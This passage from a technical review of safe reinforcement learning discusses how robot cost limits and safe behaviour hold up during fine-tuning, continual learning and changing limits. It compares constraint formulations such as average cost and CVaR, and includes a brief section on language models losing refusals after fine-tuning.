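3. The new policy takes the robot into even less familiar states, where the critic's errors are larger.

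Suppose a robot's critic, trained on a dry floor, assigns a value of 8 to taking a corner fast and 7 to taking it slowly. On the real, wet floor, the true values are 5 and 6.5. An update based on the critic's estimates favours the fast turn, and the robot slides close to the shelves, where its critic has had little training.

In a simulation of the race car with slightly altered dynamics, the ordinary algorithm's critic began to overestimate widely as the car's performance fell. With the researchers' remedies, most of the critic's errors stayed near zero.

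Their analysis treats the critic as chasing a moving target. If the policy and the data stood still, the critic's weights would settle at certain values, and e is the distance between these and the current weights. New data moves the target after every episode, and each policy update moves it again. Suppose a critic update leaves a fraction q of the error, and the algorithm makes M critic updates before each policy update. The critic's error then distorts the policy update by at most

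β × C × q^M × e

where β is the policy's learning rate and C measures how strongly errors in the critic affect the policy's update. If q is 0.9, then 90% of the error remains after one critic update and about 12% after 20. In simulation, the researchers also tested cutting the policy's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001. In this example, the two changes together make the bound about 220 times smaller.

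The formula assumes that every critic update reduces the error and that the error is small enough for a linear approximation. It explains why these changes should help, but can't predict how many critic updates a particular robot needs.

### Which remedies worked

The remedies are all small changes to standard training.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Update the policy once per 20 critic updates, at a low learning rate | Without it, no robot improved |
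| Run the frozen policy for 5 to 20 episodes before the first update | Without it, the Go1 and the race car lost performance, but the arm still learned well |
| Keep the simulator's data and mix it with real data at first | Learning was faster and more stable |
| Restore the optimiser's state and the target network from simulation | Not tested separately |

The frozen policy's episodes give the critic real data to learn from before the policy starts to change. Simulator data helps in a similar way, by keeping the critic's target from jumping as soon as real data arrives. The researchers began with equal shares of simulator and real data and moved to real data alone over five episodes, because the simulator's dynamics are wrong. In their tests, starting with a larger share of real data improved performance but made training less stable. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement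 Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) also keeps some old data when fine-tuning simulated legged robots to cope with faulty motors.

The last remedy is to restore the optimiser's running averages and the target network, as well as the policy and the critic. The running averages set the size of each weight's next change, and the target network is a slowly changing copy of the critic used to compute the critic's training targets. Restoring both avoids a sudden change in training when the robot reaches the real world, but there is no evidence of how much this helps.

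The researchers trained four simulated robots, updating the policy after every 1, 5, 10 or 20 critic updates. Updating the policy less often, combined with a lower learning rate, made training much more stable on all four. A second algorithm, TD3, gave similar results.

Successful fine-tuning brought large gains. At first the arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it. After about ten minutes of training, including resets, it succeeded almost every time, using only a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image. The Go1 became steadier when following commands it had not been trained on in simulation.

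### From reward to cost

These experiments measured only reward, and a person was responsible for resets and safety. It is still reasonable to infer that new dynamics would make a cost critic's predictions wrong in the same way, because it learns by the same rule from the same data. The policy would then move towards actions whose predicted cost is too low, just as it moves towards actions whose predicted reward is too high. In the corner example, both errors push the policy towards driving fast.

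These remedies may work less well when a robot moves from the simulator to the warehouse. If the simulator understates the cost of cornering, keeping its data keeps the cost critic's estimates too low for longer. Slow policy updates help a robot that arrives within the limit but delay the recovery of one that arrives above it. Running the frozen policy first is safe only if that policy already meets the limit in the warehouse.

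*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a constrained soft actor-critic from scratch as a comparison method. True future cost in its tasks lay between 0 and 100, but without a floor at zero, the cost critic's estimates fell to about −800 and reward collapsed. On one navigation task, reward also fell to about zero when the researchers raised the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003. Slow policy updates therefore seem to matter with a cost limit as well.

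*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds that an inaccurate cost critic can make the Lagrange multiplier drift, leaving the penalty too weak to keep the policy away from high-reward, high-cost actions.

### Direct evidence on cost critics

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate cost critics are when fine-tuning begins. They trained policies and critics on recordings of simulated robots, then continued training on the same tasks, with the same reward and environment.

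They compared the critics' ranking of actions with the true ranking, using a coefficient that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. For situations from the recordings, the cost critic scored 0.17 on one task and −0.43 on another, where it tended to rate costlier actions as less costly.

The training method explains much of this. Most recorded actions had no cost, so the critic learned to predict almost none for familiar actions. Methods that learn from recordings also deliberately raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions to keep the policy close to the data. This is sensible while the robot can't gather new experience, but it means fine-tuning starts with distorted cost estimates.

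The table shows average cost for the four main tasks on which the policy began within the limit of 20. Plain fine-tuning continues from the trained policy and critics. Marvel is the method that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Plain, a fifth of the way | Plain, at the end | Marvel, a fifth of the way | Marvel, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 11.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
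| BallRun | 3.0 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 14.0 | 71.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 17.0 | 180.5 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |

Three of the four policies had left the safe range a fifth of the way through plain fine-tuning, and two were still above the limit at the end. The fourth became too cautious, and its reward fell from 166 to 55 before recovering. When the researchers used a different algorithm for the first stage, two more policies began within the limit and finished at 100 and 50. A safe policy can therefore become unsafe during further training even when the robot's task and surroundings stay the same.

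Before fine-tuning, Marvel holds the policy fixed and retrains both critics on the recordings, without the artificial penalty on unfamiliar actions. This raised the cost critic's scores from 0.17 to 0.83 and from −0.43 to 0.49. During fine-tuning, Marvel adjusts the multiplier with a version of Stooke and colleagues' extended rule that reacts more strongly while cost is above the limit. The agents with plain fine-tuning used the same rule, so most of Marvel's advantage comes from better critics.

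Keeping the old critics still helped. On BallCircle, Marvel ended with a reward of 604 and a cost of 19.8. When Chen and colleagues instead trained new critics from random weights, the reward was 1.2 and the cost 51.

Choosing the multiplier's starting value for fine-tuning was a separate problem. On the same task, one algorithm ended the first stage with a multiplier of about 1,500, but fine-tuning needed about 0.65. Carrying over the old value would have stopped the robot from exploring, and starting at zero led to substantial constraint violations.

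Marvel did not remove the risk entirely, because its cost could still rise sharply at the start of fine-tuning. It also relies on recordings of the deployment task. A robot trained in simulation has no such recordings when it is first deployed, so an engineer would have to collect them with the frozen policy before the first update.

### Learning one task after another

A warehouse robot may change jobs many times. Continual learning is the study of agents that learn a series of tasks, and its main concern is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys the ability to do an old one. A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the training objective:

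(w/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a network weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the policy's choices on that task depend on the weight. The engineer chooses w, the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets weights that hardly mattered change freely.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested eight algorithms on three series of simulated tasks. Two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, had to run without exceeding a speed limit while they repeatedly lost legs and got them back. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping a coffee mug. The safety cost on the arm's tasks was the mug's tilt in degrees, added up over time. The safety rule never changed within a series,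 and the algorithms received notice of each new task.

The table gives average total costs for six of the algorithms. PPO is a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Forgetting is how much reward an agent had lost when it returned to a task, as a share of its reward range.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah cost | HalfCheetah forgetting | Ant cost | Arm cost | Arm success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 24% | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
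| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 24% | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO | 496 | 59% | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| Lagrangian | 831 | 28% | 1,010 | 55,758 | 12% |
| Lagrangian, extended rule | 577 | 24% | 801 | 18,057 | 1% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 18% | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |

EWC alone did not make the robots safe, because it preserves whatever the policy did before, including moving too fast. Safe EWC, developed by Coursey and colleagues, also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. It had the lowest cost on both running robots. But Ray and colleagues had argued against this kind of fixed deduction, and the arm's results show the danger, since it completed only 14% of its tasks with Safe EWC. The arm's costs varied so much between runs and tasks that small differences in that column mean little.

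CPO is the clearest example of an agent becoming less safe when its task changes. Its cost spiked when the arm moved from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same, and spiked again when the arm returned to the button later in the series. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes, which agrees with the pre-training experiment in Safety Gym. However, the arm's movements changed along with the reward, so this test also doesn't show which change caused the spikes. Safe EWC had no such spike, but its arm seldom finished the task and so may have had fewer chances to knock over the mug.

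On the running robots, every method broke the speed limit more often just after a change. The researchers made the changes severe because they wanted tasks that no single policy could handle. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) had already found, in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, that one policy could learn to cope with changes in mass or friction. A robot that meets only such changes may not need to keep learning.

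### A tighter limit on a real arm

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined a cost limit with EWC on a real KUKA arm and a realistic simulation of it. The arm had to reach a target and hold its position. Turning a joint too far incurred a cost and ended the episode.

The arm was first trained across simulators with widely varied joint behaviour and noisy observations. The algorithm compares measured cost with the limit of 0.12 and adjusts its updates accordingly. It only reduces cost when the measured value is above 0.15, and only raises reward when it is below 0.09. In between, it does both, and if the two aims would change the weights in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part of each change.

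For each target, the arm then learned for another 100 episodes of up to ten seconds. The researchers cut the cost limit to a tenth of its earlier value to discourage risky exploration. They applied the EWC penalty to the policy but not to the two critics. Like the slow policy updates that worked on the other three real robots, this gives the critics time to adjust to changes in the policy.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, reports that the arm adapted with less forgetting and kept its average cost under control in the conditions tested. This is the best evidence so far that a real robot can stay within a cost limit while it learns, but the task used only two joints and had no moving obstacles.

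### Proving that old habits survive

EWC discourages changes to important weights but does not forbid them. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, set a hard boundary instead. Their method covers tasks with a limited number of situations and has three steps:

1. List every situation in which some action could lead straight to danger, and mark the safe actions.
2. Find an interval around each network weight such that, whatever values the weights take within their intervals, the policy's most likely action in every listed situation is provably safe.
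3. Train on the new task with any standard algorithm. After each update, move any weight that has left its interval back to the edge.

The proof in the second step adds up the probabilities of the safe actions. If a situation has three safe actions with a total probability above 75%, the most likely of them must have a probability above 25%. The unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so the policy's most likely action must be safe.

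Anisimov and colleagues tested whether an agent stays safe after further training, using a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. The agent learned one map and then a second with the holes in different places. The table shows how safe the agent still was on the first map, averaged over ten runs.

| Training on the second map | Dangerous situations handled safely | Safe episodes |
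|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three agents mastered the second map, and each received an input identifying the map it was on. The agent given ordinary training chose wrongly in only 12% of the dangerous situations, but it encountered at least one of that 12% in nearly every episode. A policy can therefore keep most of its safe behavior and still act unsafely in almost every episode.

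In a second game, where the agent had to avoid poisoned apples, agents trained with PPO and with EWC also forgot some safe choices, but none of their episodes became unsafe. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt remained completely safe on the old map, but at the largest size it did slightly worse on the new one.

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task. It would suit a robot that returns to a familiar aisle after learning a new one, but it does not cover accidents in the new aisle. It also requires a complete list of dangerous situations, which an engineer could write for a small grid but not for a robot with a camera. A frozen guide is easier to apply because further training does not change its weights.

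### Language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and they or their customers often train the models further for ordinary work such as coding. Here too the safe behaviour may not survive, but this training usually differs from training in a CMDP, where cost remains part of the objective and each unsafe event pushes the policy back towards the limit. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents normally trains it only to reproduce that kind of text. This objective does not penalise harmful answers, so nothing corrects the model if it becomes more willing to give them.

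Among the robot experiments, the closest parallel to further training of a language model is ordinary PPO on the frozen lake, where training on the second map did nothing to preserve what the agent had learned about the holes in the first. A language model is so much larger and more varied that we can't use this result to estimate how much it would forget.

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), which limits the same divergence when fine-tuning robot policies, warns that such a limit does not rule out unsafe behaviour. The divergence is an average, so it can be small even if the model has changed its answers to a few dangerous requests.

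To enforce an explicit limit on harmful answers during fine-tuning, a developer would have to include dangerous requests in the new training data and count the harmful answers, for example with a second model that flags them. Without such a limit, the developer can give the model the same dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning and compare its answers. This can reveal before release that the model has stopped refusing some requests, but only for the kinds of request tested.

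## Is a limit on average cost a sufficient safety requirement?

Most of the methods described so far aim to keep a policy's average cost within a limit, before and during further training. But two policies with the same average cost can pose very different dangers.

Suppose the limit on average cost is 10 per episode. A steady policy incurs a cost of 5 in every episode, for example by brushing five shelves. An erratic policy incurs no cost in 99 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 500 in the remaining one. Both policies average 5 per episode, so both meet the limit.

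### Four requirements

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. They include limits on average cost, on the probability of any violation, and on the cost of every single step. Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst share α of episodes, it is

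CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where C is the total cost of an episode and q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, set α to 0.1 and require the worst tenth of episodes to meet the same limit as the average.

| Requirement | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
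| Average cost of at most 10 | E[C] ≤ 10 | 5, passes | 5, passes |
| Worst tenth averages at most 10 | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 10 | 5, passes | 50, fails |
| Any violation in at most 5% of episodes | P(C > 0) ≤ 0.05 | 100%, fails | 1%, passes |
| No violation at any step | P(C > 0) = 0 | Fails | Fails |

In 100 episodes of the erratic policy, one has a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of zero. The worst 10% of episodes therefore average 50. The worst 1% would average 500, but the worst 50% would average only 10 and meet the limit.

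The limit on the probability of a violation reverses the ranking, because brushing one shelf and causing a disaster each count as one violation. The result also depends on how a violation is defined. If only episodes with a cost above 10 count as violations, the steady policy has none and both policies meet the limit.

What "safe transfer" means therefore depends on the method. CPO, SPiDR, SaGui and Dejavu limit average cost, so they could accept either policy. Dejavu's 10% is the chance of ever deploying a policy whose average cost is too high, not the chance of an accident. SQRL limits the probability of a failure, and SafeAdapt rules out unsafe choices in a list of known situations.

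### The case for limiting the average

Average cost is much easier to optimise than the probability of any violation. Wachi and colleagues point out that expected cost, like expected reward, is a sum over steps, which suits the Lagrangian method. The probability of any violation is not such a sum, because an episode with two collisions counts the same as an episode with one.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, met this difficulty when training a humanoid robot and a drone. Their theory covers a direct limit on the probability of a violation, but using one tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They trained on total cost instead, relying on the inequality

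P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

An engineer who wants violations in at most 1% of episodes can therefore limit the average number of unsafe steps per episode to 0.01. This limit is often much stricter than necessary. If the erratic policy takes 500 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest, it meets the 1% target, but its average of 5 is 500 times the limit.

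Discounting weakens the guarantee because later violations count for less. With 500 steps and γ = 0.99, a nominal limit of 1% guarantees a limit of only about 30%, according to the formula of Mestres and colleagues. The engineer can restore the 1% guarantee by tightening the cost limit further.

An average also suits frequent, minor harms. Suppose each unit of cost is a scuffed box that the company replaces at a fixed price. Then 500 scuffs in one day cost as much as five a day for 100 days, so the company has little reason to prefer the steady policy.

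### The case against

This reasoning fails when harm is irreversible, because 99 harmless days do nothing for a person the robot crushes on the hundredth. The engineer could assign such an accident a very high cost, say 100,000, so that an average limit of 10 allows it in at most one in 10,000 episodes. But the engineer must then put a numerical value on an injury, and the cost critic has to predict an accident that the robot will rarely, if ever, experience.

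Large costs in a few episodes also occur in practice. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with an average cost limit of 25. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes. The exception was CPO on one task, where the cost averaged 19 overall but 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

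Tetteh and Fleming tried replacing the limit on average cost with four families of stricter constraints, including some that penalised the worst episodes directly. On two navigation tasks, reward fell towards zero before the costliest tenth of episodes came within the limit. But on simulated running tasks, several methods kept the costliest tenth within the limit and still earned high rewards.

They suggest that how well a method controls the worst episodes depends on how often a policy can be both safe and successful. On one running task, their own method was safe in every test episode and earned high reward. On a button-pressing task, it was safe in only 7% of episodes. Another difference between the two kinds of task could explain these results, because all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, which are closer to a warehouse robot's job.

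*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that WCSAC, a leading method for limiting CVaR, can fail to find a policy that meets the limit in complex environments.

### What a few trials can establish

Rare accidents are also hard to detect in tests. If a policy causes an accident in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest accident rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

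p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without an accident | Highest compatible accident rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten trials without an accident therefore don't rule out an accident rate of about one in four, even if later conditions match those of the trials.

A short test can also favour the wrong policy. The erratic policy has a 90% chance of incurring no cost in ten trials, while the steady policy incurs a cost of 5 every time. Even over 100 episodes, the number that Tetteh and Fleming used, the erratic policy has a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. Its measured average cost and CVaR would then both be zero.

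### When the limit changes

The warehouse may change its limit after deployment, for example from 10 to 5 when more people start working in the aisles.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced CCPO in 2023 to avoid retraining the policy for each new limit. The policy receives the limit as an extra input. Its critics multiply one set of numbers that describes the situation and action by another that describes the limit, which lets them estimate reward and cost under limits they were not trained on. For each limit, the algorithm calculates which actions to favour and trains the policy to imitate them.

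The researchers collected data with cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested 13 limits from 10 to 70. The table gives the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit. The first alternative adds the limit as an input to an ordinary Lagrangian method, and the second blends two policies trained for the nearest limits.

| Task | CCPO | Limit as an input only | Blend of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
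| Ball, circle | 0.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Car, circle | 1.6 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Drone, run | 0.2 | 8.7 | 48.0 |
| Ant, run | 3.1 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

CCPO had the smallest excess on four of the five tasks but did not eliminate it. An engineer who needs a limit of 5 should therefore specify a lower one.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simpler method, CAPS, which learns from recordings. In its basic form, CAPS trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. At each step, each policy outputs an action. CAPS discards any action for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost exceeds the limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If it discards both, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost.

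Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6. The predicted future cost is 5 for driving fast and 2 for driving slowly, so CAPS selects driving slowly. If the warehouse raises the limit to 12, CAPS can select driving fast without retraining.

When results were averaged over three limits per task, CAPS met the requirement on 34 of 38 simulated tasks, compared with 19 for the next best method. At the tightest limits (5 or 10, depending on the task), it met the requirement on only 18. It is therefore least reliable when the warehouse's safety limit is stricter than usual.

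CAPS also doesn't protect against the kind of accident the erratic policy causes. An action with a 1% chance of costing 500 has an expected cost of 5, which is within a limit of 10. Chemingui and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous costs undermine their guarantee. Even with perfect cost predictions, the guarantee allows the average cost to exceed the limit by up to T × ε, where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the most that chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in one step. If ε is 500 and an episode has 100 steps, the guarantee allows the average to exceed the limit by up to 50,000.

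Later methods limit average cost more reliably. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) met a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks with a policy that also accepts new limits. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates in advance which remaining cost budgets are enough to finish safely, and removes actions that would leave too little. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget to set a maximum cost for the next action.

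These methods let an engineer change the limit in a safety requirement, but not necessarily the quantity it applies to. Hu and colleagues limit expected cost, so giving their policy a lower limit would not guarantee that the probability of an accident stays below a given level.

### States that only look safe

A robot that is too close to a shelf to stop in time still has a cost of zero until it hits the shelf. A rule against any violation must therefore also exclude states from which a violation is unavoidable.

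Recordings can hide such states. If a person stops the robot just before each collision, every recorded state looks safe, including those that would have ended in a crash. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, designed PROCO for recordings with few or no violations:

1. A language model reads a description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. The algorithm checks it against the safe recordings and up to 100 unsafe examples, and asks for a new version if it misses an unsafe example or flags too few or too many safe states.
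2. A second model learns the robot's dynamics from the recordings. The algorithm uses it to simulate what could have happened next and keeps the futures that contain a violation.
3. A critic learns from these futures which states lead to a violation whatever the robot does, and the policy learns to avoid them.

The critic estimates

V(s) = lowest value, over all policies, of the highest h on the path from s

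where h is positive in an unsafe state and zero or negative elsewhere. If V(s) is positive, even the best policy will eventually break the rule.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. In the best combination, PROCO raised the number of tasks on which the method was safe from none to 15. Average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards in the recordings.

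The paper's tests were also less strict than PROCO's goal of no violations, since they counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10. The average cost rounded to zero on only two of the 17 tasks.

### Is there a cost to measure?

All these requirements assume that someone can tell when an unsafe event happens. A simulator records every contact, but a real robot may have no sensor that detects a light touch or a near miss. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* states that its method needs cost signals and that choosing a suitable budget may take expert knowledge.

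Missing signals especially harm fine-tuning. If a bumper registers only half of all contacts, the Lagrangian method can settle at a measured cost of 10 when the true cost is 20. SaGui's guide would take over only after the first registered contact, and Dejavu would approve candidates based on recordings that omit half the events. A frozen policy can run without a cost signal, but the engineer would still not know whether it met the limit.

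A person can supply the signal, as in the robot-arm tests of FARL, where a failure meant someone had to step in. This works for 50 supervised episodes but not for a warehouse that runs day and night.

PROCO is a partial substitute, because a written cost function can label events that nobody has labelled. However, the function can use only what the robot's sensors measure. If they do not detect a person in the aisle, no cost function can count a near miss, and the engineer has to install better sensors before fine-tuning under a limit on near misses.
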